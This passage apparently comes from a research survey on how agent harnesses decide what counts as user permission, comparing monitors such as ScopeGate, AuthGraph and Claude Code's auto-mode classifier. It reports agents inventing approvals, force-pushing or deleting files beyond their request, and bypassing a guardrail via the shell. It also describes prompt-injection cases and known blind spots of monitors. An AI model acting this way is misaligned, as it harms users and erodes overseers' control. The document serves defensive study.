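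Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a project that contained secret files, running 131 trials with each. With the wrapper, neither model revealed a secret. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. MiniMax did worst when the user simply asked for the secrets or claimed to be an administrator, revealing them in 8 of 11 such trials.

On AgentDojo, TACIT let through one attack in 1,926 trials. The attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in some reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and the benchmark counted the attack as successful because the quote named the other hotel. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL failed in the same way in its original evaluation.

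Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's utility as comparable to CaMeL's, but the results vary widely. With o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks and CaMeL 81.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks and CaMeL 1.4%. Having to write Scala doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. On a set of customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls.

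The guarantee covers only the typed code. If the agent may run an outside program, such as a shell command, the compiler can't check what that program does, so TACIT relies on a list of permitted commands instead.

### What the benchmarks leave out

In AgentDojo and InjecAgent, an attacker writes the text that misleads the agent. DelegateGuard's tests also hide attacks in shared memory and in messages between agents, but an attacker still writes them. None of these tests measures how often an agent invents an approval or treats its harness's summary as an order. A model could do either in an ordinary run, and the benchmark would record only whether it completed the task.

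The results therefore give indirect evidence about self-injection, and the strength of that evidence depends on why each attack failed. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking suite. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or a file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The plan should protect equally well against the agent's own text, provided the agent writes the plan before the stray line appears. DelegateGuard's limits on destinations should carry over too, because the monitor applies them regardless of who suggested the action.

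In the other 47 combinations, the plan already contained calls that the attacker could exploit, so stopping the attack could depend on recognising untrusted data. These results carry over less well to agents acting on their own earlier outputs, because a system that tags a stranger's email as untrusted may not tag the agent's own statement that "the user has agreed". In CaMeL and LLMbda, some of the agent's own text starts out as trusted.

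Hu's experiments with missing "unverified" markers come closer, since the false claim is presented as coming from a planning agent. But they tested whether another model would approve an action, not whether a token or a grant would stop it. A direct test could take AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, add a rule that the agent must wait for approval before certain calls, and insert a false approval, in the agent's own words, into its notes or summary. It would count how many of those calls went through, and how many went through when the user really had approved them.

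## Who may grant permission, and in what form

A harness that makes its agent wait for approval needs a rule for recognising approval. The proof that an agent's text can't enlarge its authority assumed that every grant happens outside the model. If the harness treats the agent's own sentence as a grant, that assumption fails, and unforgeable references don't help.

Suppose a clerk asks a support agent to deal with a complaint, and the agent proposes a $150 refund. Before the refund goes through, a reference monitor (a component outside the model that checks every action) could consult the spending limits the company set in advance, the clerk's request, or the whole conversation, much of which the agent wrote. Designers disagree about which of these should count as permission and whether the monitor may use a model to interpret them.

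### Rules that no model helped to write

Mellafe Zuvic accepts only the company's limits, and only if no model had any part in writing them. The audit described earlier found that three common toolkits don't check a call's argument values against any such limits by default.

Adding the missing check takes some care. LangChain lets developers attach callbacks, functions that run when the agent uses a tool, but these are meant for observing calls, and their return values don't reliably stop one. In LlamaIndex, the agent pauses for human approval only if the tool's author coded the pause.

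Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, contains no language model. It receives the name of the tool, the arguments and some trusted context from the harness, and applies five checks:

1. Scope: the operator's policy must list the tool.
2. Authorization: every argument that the policy restricts must have a value from an approved list. For a change of payout account, the list might contain only the merchant's verified account.
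3. Money ceiling: an amount must be an ordinary finite number between zero and the limit.
4. Idempotency: for some tools, the harness must supply a trusted key that identifies the request, which limits the damage from repeated calls.
5. Default refusal: ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 disguised or malformed calls, such as account names with look-alike letters, and the final version of ScopeGate refused them all. An earlier prototype had let one through because its amount was "NaN" ("not a number"), and checking whether NaN is greater than the limit returns false. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and was given the reason for each refusal before trying again. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test, but with so few calls,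 a monitor that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate ones would still have about a 6% chance of passing.

The argument for such a monitor is strongest for low-cost models. Mellafe Zuvic measured how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized call when an injected instruction looked like part of the task. The average was 60.3% for 12 low-cost models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. ScopeGate treats every model alike, regardless of why the model made a call. It would refuse an agent that invented an account number just as it would refuse one that had read the number on a malicious web page.

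But ScopeGate can't check whether anyone wants a payment today. If the policy allows refunds of up to $200 to existing customers, and the support agent writes "the clerk has approved this" to itself, its refund of $150 passes all five checks. Fixed rules limit the damage from an invented approval but don't detect it.

Mellafe Zuvic's rule about where the policy may come from also covers cases where an agent influences the policy indirectly. Suppose ScopeGate takes its list of verified accounts from the company's supplier database, which another agent is allowed to update. That agent could record an invented account number, and ScopeGate would then accept payments to it. A company could easily overlook this risk because people don't usually think of a supplier database as a set of permissions.

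The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation, which keeps the agent from changing it but also prevents the clerk from adding a new supplier halfway through a task, even if the clerk is authorized to do so. Taken literally, the rule would also forbid most ordinary approvals. When an agent proposes a payment and the clerk presses "approve", a model wrote the proposal and the clerk's approval turned it into a permission. A more workable rule would let a model draft a permission but give the draft no force until a principal adopts it, using a control that the model can't operate. Its weakness is that the principal might adopt the draft without reading it.

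### A plan drawn from the user's request alone

Few operators can list every task in advance, so something has to turn each request into permissions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, give this job to a planning model that reads only the user's prompt and the list of available tools. Their system, AuthGraph, works as follows:

1. The planning model writes an "authorization graph". This lists the tool calls that the task should need and, for each security-critical argument, where its value may come from.
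2. The agent carries out the task in the usual way and reads whatever it needs.
3. Another model builds a second graph, which records the agent's calls and the information behind them.
4. A checker compares the two graphs and blocks calls that don't fit.

In their example, a user asks the agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and put the trip in a calendar. An attacker has planted instructions in a hotel listing to use the flight code EVIL-123 and visit a web page. The plan accepts a flight code only from the flight search results. When the agent tries to book EVIL-123, the checker finds only FL-456 and FL-789 in those results and detects the attack. It also blocks the visit to the web page, which is unrelated to the booking. The agent makes one other unplanned call, to check the calendar, and the checker allows it as a reasonable extra step.

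Write u for the user's prompt and K for the list of tools. The plan P is a random draw from the planning model g:

P ~ g( · | u, K)

The planning model doesn't receive the record of what the agent has read and written, so an attacker can fill that record with instructions without changing the chance of getting any particular plan. Wang and colleagues make this argument about injected text, but it applies equally to an agent's notes and invented replies. If the user asked only for proofreading, the agent can't add publishing to the plan by writing "publish".

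Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The table shows their results with GPT-4o. SecAlign, included for comparison, retrains the model itself to prioritize legitimate instructions.

| Defense | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed without an attack |
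|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| SecAlign | 2% | 76% | 9% | 55% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDyn but completed none of the tasks, probably because its fixed plans don't suit open-ended work. AuthGraph was slightly less secure but much more flexible. It took nearly twice as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took about nine times as long.

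Some of that flexibility comes from asking models to make judgements after the plan is finished. When the agent calls an unplanned tool, a model usually decides whether the call is a sensible extra step or a sign of an attack. Removing this check raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 1% to 21%, a larger increase than removing either of the other two checks caused. The checker also falls back on a model when it can't find an argument's exact value in the permitted source. So what the agent reads or writes can't influence the original plan, but it could influence some decisions about whether a call fits that plan.

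A more basic objection is that a model still interprets the request, which Mellafe Zuvic's rule forbids. Keeping the planning model away from the agent's record largely answers the charge of circular reasoning for text that arrives later, but it doesn't protect against hostile text inside the request. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, a user pastes an article about productivity into a message. The article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward the results to a stranger. A planning model that read only this message would still read the attack. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers can't alter the user's instructions, but people who paste text without reading it break that assumption.

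The planning model can also misunderstand the request. If a user writes "clean up old branches" and the plan includes deleting branches on the shared server, the checker will treat the deletion as authorized, because it now judges the agent against the plan instead of the original request.

Conditional permission causes a different problem. Suppose the user writes, "Correct the draft, show it to me, and publish it once I'm happy." The plan has to include publishing. If the agent then invents the user's reply, "I'm happy with it", the call to publish still fits the plan, because the tool is in it and the draft came from the right source. AuthGraph's rules cover the order of calls and the sources of arguments, and Wang and colleagues don't describe a rule that makes a call depend on the user's later consent. A designer could add one, but the checker would need a reliable way to recognise that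 consent.

For some requests, the planning model has to read what the agent has found. If a user asks the agent to reply to urgent emails, for example, the agent must open the inbox to learn which ones are urgent. AuthGraph marks a step for replanning and lists the tools that the later plan may use. The planning model then reads the emails and writes the extra steps, and ordinary code checks that each tool they use is on the list. If the user had written "carry on with the plan in your notes", the planning model would read the agent's notes in the same way. The list would limit which tools the notes could make the agent use, but within that limit the notes would have much the same standing as the user's request. Wang and colleagues accept this, reasoning that the user chose to trust the text.

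AuthGraph also depends on the harness to pick out the user's prompt correctly. In the earlier example of the late report, the main agent told a subagent to restart the reporting database, and the harness presented this as the user's message. A planning model attached to the subagent would produce a plan for restarting the database. Wang and colleagues designed AuthGraph for single agents and don't claim that it works for teams.

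### A second model that judges consent

Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to check whether the user has consented to each risky action. Harmless tools, such as those that only read files, skip this check. Edits inside the project folder skip it too, because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the model. When auto mode starts, Claude Code also drops some permissions the user granted earlier, such as blanket shell access, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

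The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results and all of the agent's prose, including its descriptions of its own calls. It removes the prose because the agent might otherwise persuade the classifier, for instance by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" an action earlier. This directly defends against self-injection. If the user asks for an article to be proofread, and the agent writes "Please deploy" in its own turn and then tries to deploy the article, the classifier receives only the proofreading request and the attempt to deploy.

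Khullar and colleagues moved the action into a new conversation to counter models' leniency when judging their own work. The classifier does something similar, but is also given the user's real messages. Anthropic also tried including the agent's prose and the tool results, but that version caught less overreach. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

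Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and a message like "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. The default rules also block the agent from changing its own permission settings, which helps ensure that permission comes from outside the model.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the same model looks at the case again and reasons about it before deciding. In March 2026, Anthropic published these error rates, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier:

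| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Blocks a harmless call | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases in which an agent overreached | Allows the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Allows the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. A 17% miss rate on 52 cases is about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who had switched off permission checks altogether, as Dwyer had, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

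In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected that the agent was about to delete something or overwrite shared history. It wrongly accepted something the user had really said as consent for that action. One user had written "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to force-push, which replaces the history on the server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic calls such statements "approval-shaped evidence". Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

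These misses are overreading in the sense used earlier, because a principal did write the words. They are still relevant to self-injection, because a classifier that accepts a vague approval from the user would probably accept an equally vague one written by the agent if the harness had recorded it as the user's message. Removing the agent's prose works only when the harness can identify which text is the agent's. Claude Code failed to meet this condition when a fault made it treat scheduled tasks and webhooks as keyboard input. Subagents raise the same difficulty, which is why auto mode also checks delegated work before it starts.

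The classifier also loses information about where values came from. Suppose a user writes "cancel my job", and the agent tries to cancel job abc123. Without the tool results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or made up the ID. Anthropic still withholds tool results because they are the main route for prompt injection. The default is to block the action, since the job might belong to someone else. In AuthGraph, the planning model might accept a job ID from the list of running jobs, and the checker could confirm that abc123 appears there. But a colleague's job would appear there too, so confirming the ID's source would not establish who owned the job.

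The design also leaves a gap that Anthropic doesn't discuss. If the agent asks in ordinary prose, "Shall I force-push to the shared branch?" and the user answers "yes", the classifier receives the answer without the question and has to infer what the user agreed to. It might block an action the user had just approved, or treat a "yes" to a different question as approval. A user can avoid this by typing "yes, force-push to the shared branch", but people rarely answer questions that way.

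When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to finish the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, the harness ends the process. These limits matter when an agent treats an approval it invented as real, because it then has good reason to keep trying.

### A typed "yes" and an approval tied to one action

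The meaning of a user's "yes" depends on the question it answers, which the agent usually wrote. If the agent asks whether to do "a small cleanup" and the user agrees, the user has approved only a phrase, and the agent decides afterwards which files it covers. The "yes" also stays in the context after the agent has acted on it, where it may look like approval for the next cleanup. Once the harness has compacted the conversation, the only record of the approval may be a line in a summary, in the agent's words.

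A harness can instead keep approvals in a record of its own. When the agent proposes an action a, the harness shows it to the user and, if the user agrees, stores

r = ⟨p, H(a), e, n⟩

Here p is the principal who approved, e is the time at which the approval expires, and n is the number of uses left. H(a) is a hash of the complete action, including the tool, its arguments, and the contents of anything the tool will publish or run. When the agent later attempts an action a′ at time t, the reference monitor allows it only if

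H(a′) = H(a), t < e and n > 0

and then reduces n by one. The approved draft in the earlier publishing example is a special case. No part of the test depends on the conversation, so the agent can write "approved" in its notes as often as it likes without affecting the result.

Engineers have begun to recommend similar measures. In *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, Stevens (2026) recommends safeguards for when a model follows an injected instruction, including a bound approval and a decision record for each request.

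A record can also cover a class of actions. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that stores who granted the authority, who received it, which targets it covers, how long it lasts, which kinds of action it allows, and what to do about anything it doesn't cover. The issuer must be a trusted source, such as the user or the organisation's policy. A record issued by a web page or a tool's output is invalid, because "untrusted resources cannot mint authority". The authority for a single step can be narrower than the authority for the whole task but never wider. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of each sensitive action, and that estimate can only make the monitor stricter.

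With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, AIRGuard reduced successful attacks on the AgentTrap benchmark from 36.3% to 5.5%. Those attacks came from outsiders, but the same record should also help when the agent wrote the misleading text, provided that the issuer field is correct. If a harness fills in "the user" for every message under the user tag, the record will name the wrong issuer whenever the agent's own text arrives under that tag.

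How the harness collects an approval matters as much as how it stores it. Users should see the actual call, because the agent's description may be wrong for the same reason the call is. They also need a control the agent can't operate. *The Agent Clicks Approve* points out that a browser agent acts under the user's login, so the agent may be able to click an approval button on an ordinary web page. A prompt on the user's phone would be safer, unless the agent can use the phone as well.

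Finally, the monitor should read the user's answer from the approval record, not from text that the harness passes back to the model. In the planning interview described earlier, a broken tool kept reporting answers that the user had never given. A monitor that checked for a stored approval would have found none.

Exact approvals work well for payments, deletions and publication, where the user can see beforehand what will happen, but much less well for open-ended work. Someone who asks an agent to fix the failing tests can't approve each edit in advance, because the agent hasn't worked out the edits yet. The agent could ask about each edit as it comes up, but Anthropic found that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and warns that people stop paying close attention. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Still,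 it is a reason to save exact approvals for the few actions that are hard to undo, and to let the typed request cover the rest within firm limits.

### What developers tell their models to accept

The systems above restrain a model from outside. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules about which text their models should treat as permission. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI gave the assistant's own messages no authority and told the model not to let them affect how it interprets higher-ranking principles. For long tasks, OpenAI wanted the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. Only the original user or developer could approve a change to the scope, even one plainly in the user's interest. Any subagents had to work within the same scope.

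OpenAI compared this to capability-based security. The document suggested recording the scope in a structured form, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that the platform could enforce it. The comparison is fair if the harness enforces the scope, which would then work much like a grant. But if the scope exists only as text in the model's context, it influences what the agent tries to do without limiting its authority.

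OpenAI has revised the document several times since then, and published a reorganized version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. This makes it more important to distinguish what a user would probably want from what they have permitted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an older one and found the chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source, "fundamentally unchanged". The assistant's text therefore probably still ranks below everything a principal writes.

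Some of the changes bear on invented approvals. Under a new note, the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action, which would cover an agent that asks a subagent to do what it may not do itself. Under another passage, the model should not treat its prediction of what the user might decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI wrote this about helping people reflect on their choices, for example before they send an angry email, but it also fits self-injection. A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, so an invented "Yes, please commit" is in effect a prediction of the user's reply, and the user has not yet agreed even if that prediction is right.

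The principle that the model should control the side effects of its actions has moved from the root level, where no user could override it, to the user level, where an explicit user instruction can. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. It could make a difference for an agent that mistakes its own text for the user's. A false user message telling the agent not to worry about side effects could now override the principle if the agent believed the message came from the user.

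The revision also adds a subsection on how earlier conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This is a reasonable use of memory, provided that the agent doesn't treat a preference as permission. For example, a stored note that the user likes to deploy on Fridays may help an agent choose when to ask about a deployment, but the agent still needs the user's approval to deploy.

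Written rules also have limits that no wording can remove. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target that the company's released models don't yet fully meet, and adds that it covers the model and not the whole product. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports the same admission about the October 2026 version. Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard's rules without enforcement, by putting them in the model's prompt and leaving its tool calls unchecked, and found that the rules alone helped only modestly.

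Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, an instance of Claude that directs other agents should treat their replies as information. If a helper reports that "the user has approved the restart", the directing agent should check for the user's actual approval before restarting anything, because the report may be false. A helper is in a weaker position when the directing agent reports an approval, because it is supposed to give weight to that agent's instructions and usually can't see the user's messages. If the harness kept a record of approvals, the directing agent could include the record's identifier with its instruction. The reference monitor would look up the identifier when the helper tried to restart the database, so neither agent would have to rely on the other's claim.

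## Costs and tradeoffs in practice

A reference monitor can look up an approval record in a fraction of a second, but the record provides little protection if the user pressed "approve" without reading the request. Narrow authority takes up people's time and attention, and it can delay or block legitimate work. Users who find this too burdensome can often turn the protection off, so a strict design may protect them less than a looser one they would tolerate.

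### Human attention

By August 2026, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented, so they don't approve everything by reflex. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

To test how carefully people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own code, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's classifier on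 the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using people as a backup would have added little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The share of dangerous commands the testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

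Anthropic was evaluating its own product, in a post announcing that auto mode would become the default on several plans. The testers had none of their own work to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. The commands were also clearly dangerous, but the classifier's 17% miss rate on real overreach in March suggests that it does worse when the question is what the user agreed to. An agent that has invented an approval may propose something ordinary, such as publishing an article. A user who reads that prompt knows whether they asked for publication, while the classifier has to infer it from their messages.

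Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This supports the tester study, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about agent security, asked for more independent confirmation of another result in the same post, on prompt injection.

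*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closer to self-injection because it involved no attacker. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to approve every action still approved these seven 40% of the time. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because the prompts were few and described each action in plain language. Participants may also have wanted some of the actions they approved. For example, most let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome.

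Carefully reviewing an agent's finished code doesn't make up for carelessly approving its actions, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

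If attention runs out, asking more questions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ requests is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

In Turan's simulation, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. With C = 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% through. Turan assumed these reliability figures instead of measuring them. Anthropic's testers were far less reliable than the simulated reviewer even at the start, but they also became less reliable over a session.

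### How friction restores ambient authority

Each permission prompt gives the user a reason to turn off prompts altogether. In Claude Code, users can write allow-rules that let certain commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, but doesn't state whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with rules. The Python rule names only Python, but it lets the agent do almost anything the user can, because a Python program can delete files, send data to a website or start other programs.

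Users also have quicker ways to stop the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Standing approvals bring ambient authority back into a system that was designed to ask for permission. Suppose a user clicks "don't ask again" because the agent keeps running the same test script. If the resulting rule covers all Python programs, it also covers the one the agent writes next week after reading "the user wants the old data deleted" in its own notes. The note doesn't give the agent any new authority, because the agent already starts each session with nearly all of the user's authority, which the user granted to avoid being interrupted.

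Auto mode suspends the broadest allow-rules only until the user switches to another mode. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise designers more generally not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired. They also suggest letting users specify whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. Otherwise, a user who refuses one command for deleting a folder may have to refuse several equivalent ones.

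### Misused files and reversible actions

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness. In the cases of harm or attack where they could tell whether the user recovered, 40% involved a permanent loss. The table lists the causes they identified, and a report can have more than one.

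| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose a wrong action | 130 | It deleted files that the user had asked it to archive |
| The model did not follow an instruction | 56 | Compaction had removed the instruction from the context |
| The model followed a prompt injection | 21 | A web page made the agent leak secrets |
| A guardrail failed | 147 | The harness refused to read a file, so the agent read it through the shell |
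| The policy was too loose or too strict | 130 | The agent could overwrite any file in the project, including passwords |
| The user had approved everything in advance | 80 | The user had switched off the prompts |
| The prompt did not show the command's effects | 31 | A routine-looking script contained other code |

These counts don't measure how often agents misuse files, because people tend to report dramatic losses. The study also didn't count self-injection separately. But prompt injection contributed to only 21 of the reports, so protection against hostile text would not have prevented most of the incidents. In 28 reports, an instruction had disappeared from the agent's context, the same loss of limits that other researchers measured in summaries.

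Zhong and colleagues propose making changes to files reversible, so that users don't have to judge each command before it runs. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the disk and works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS keeps any changes in a separate area and leaves the real files alone.
2. YoloFS lists the changed files for the agent, which can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong.
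3. If the command tries to open a file that the rules don't cover, such as a private key, YoloFS pauses it and asks the user.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and either keeps or discards them. The agent can't do this itself, and it can't edit the access rules.

If an agent misreads its own note and overwrites a list of sources, YoloFS confines the change to a separate copy, so the user can discard it. The agent is unlikely to undo the change itself, because it believes the user wanted it. In a partly comparable test, Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as a normal part of the task, and only a user's final review could have caught it.

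On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code with YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time and needed the user 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 times without it. On a realistic programming job, YoloFS ran as fast as an ordinary Linux file system, apart from 3.5 extra seconds to save more than 100,000 files at the end.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, got weaker results from YoloFS with a different model as the agent. Of 102 tasks with hidden damage, 35.3% ended in harm, apparently without a person reviewing the changes at the end. Their own system, Caper, also runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, but a separate model then compares the observed effects with the user's task and decides whether to keep them. This reduced the figure to 7.8%. On another set of tasks, which included password leaks, the rate of harm was about the same with YoloFS (21.2%) as with no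 protection (19.7%). An agent that can restore deleted files still can't take back a password it has sent. Likewise, even if Dwyer had taken the unfinished article offline, its readers would still have known what it said.

### Writing and maintaining policies

Narrower grants need someone to decide what each task requires. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how well automatic systems do this. They worked out which tool calls each of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks needed. Then they presented each system with calls that the task didn't need and recorded which it would have allowed. In one task, the agent must raise a rent payment to 1,200. A system should allow that change but refuse a call to the same tool that sets the amount to 12,000 or changes a different payment.

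Each unneeded call c has a weight w(c) of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether its effects are reversible and whether they reach other people or their money. The score is

leakage = (sum of w(c) over unneeded calls allowed) / (sum of w(c) over all unneeded calls)

If a task had only two unneeded calls, a balance check with weight 1 and a payment to a stranger with weight 27, a system that allowed only the balance check would score 1/28, or about 4%. This measure suits self-injection better than an attack success rate because it counts what the agent could do, regardless of what prompts it.

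The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the permission decisions. Progent and AC4A have a model write a policy for each task, and Permission Assistant has a model predict whether the user would allow each call.

| Method | Leakage | Change in share of tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only the tools the task needs | 35.5% | Not tested |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | −3.4 points |
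| AC4A | 11.1% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 0.0 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | −11.3 points |
| Allow only the exact arguments the task needs | 0.2% | Not tested |

The score for auto mode covers fewer calls than the others, so it is only roughly comparable. The first and last rows used the benchmark's own solutions, which no company has for its real tasks. These rows show that choosing the right tools leaves more than a third of the unneeded authority, weighted by harm, and that most of the remaining work is restricting the tools' arguments.

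More security did not always mean fewer completed tasks. Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but the agent completed 87.6% of the tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. A poorly fitted policy can block useful calls without blocking many additional dangerous ones, which leaves the user with unfinished work. CaMeL also blocked 594 of 1,432 calls the agent was entitled to make for its tasks.

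Yan's experiment suggests that users who write the policy themselves may not want to decide in advance. One group of 35 participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. The choices were "allow", "ask" and "never", and participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who reviewed each action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

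The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but setting them took time, so the total time was not reliably shorter. The rules would probably save more time over months of use. Participants who set rules also approved more, perhaps because they felt that their rules already protected them, but the study can't confirm this.

Tools for writing such rules are also immature. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions and compares them with five commercial agents. It finds large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, especially between the research systems and the products.

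### Tasks whose needs nobody can list in advance

A developer who asks an agent to find out why a program crashes can't list in advance the files the agent will need, because finding the right files is most of the job. Users may remove a policy that is too strict. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

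One way to handle this is to revise the policy during the task. Progent starts with a policy based on the request, then updates it as tool results arrive. When Sharma and colleagues turned the updates off, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.1%, while the share of necessary calls that Progent allowed hardly changed. The updates therefore removed authority that the task didn't need. But a model writes them after reading tool results, so those results have some influence over what the agent may do. Mellafe Zuvic's rule against model-written policy would forbid this. A harness could reduce the risk by letting updates narrow the policy but never widen it, though it would then need another way to grant access that the task turns out to require.

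YoloFS leaves the decision to the user, who sees the file's path and can allow access once or set a rule for later. The user answers a concrete question when they know more about the task, but they also get more prompts.

### Delay and computing costs

Asking a person to approve actions is slow. In Yan's study, participants who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. At that rate, a coding session with 200 approval prompts would take a developer 26 minutes, not counting the interruptions to other work.

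Automatic checks are usually faster. In Wu and colleagues' Caper tests, the approving model took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide. Running a command in the disposable workspace added about half a second if the model allowed it, and 1.5 seconds if the system had to undo it. These delays are small compared with CaMeL's ninefold slowdown. The approving model cost 1.9 cents per task with a report of the command's effects and 1.7 cents without one.

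Whoever runs the agent normally pays for the extra computation. Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its main individual and team plans for the computation the classifier uses, which may persuade more people to leave auto mode on.

### Withholding the agent's own notes

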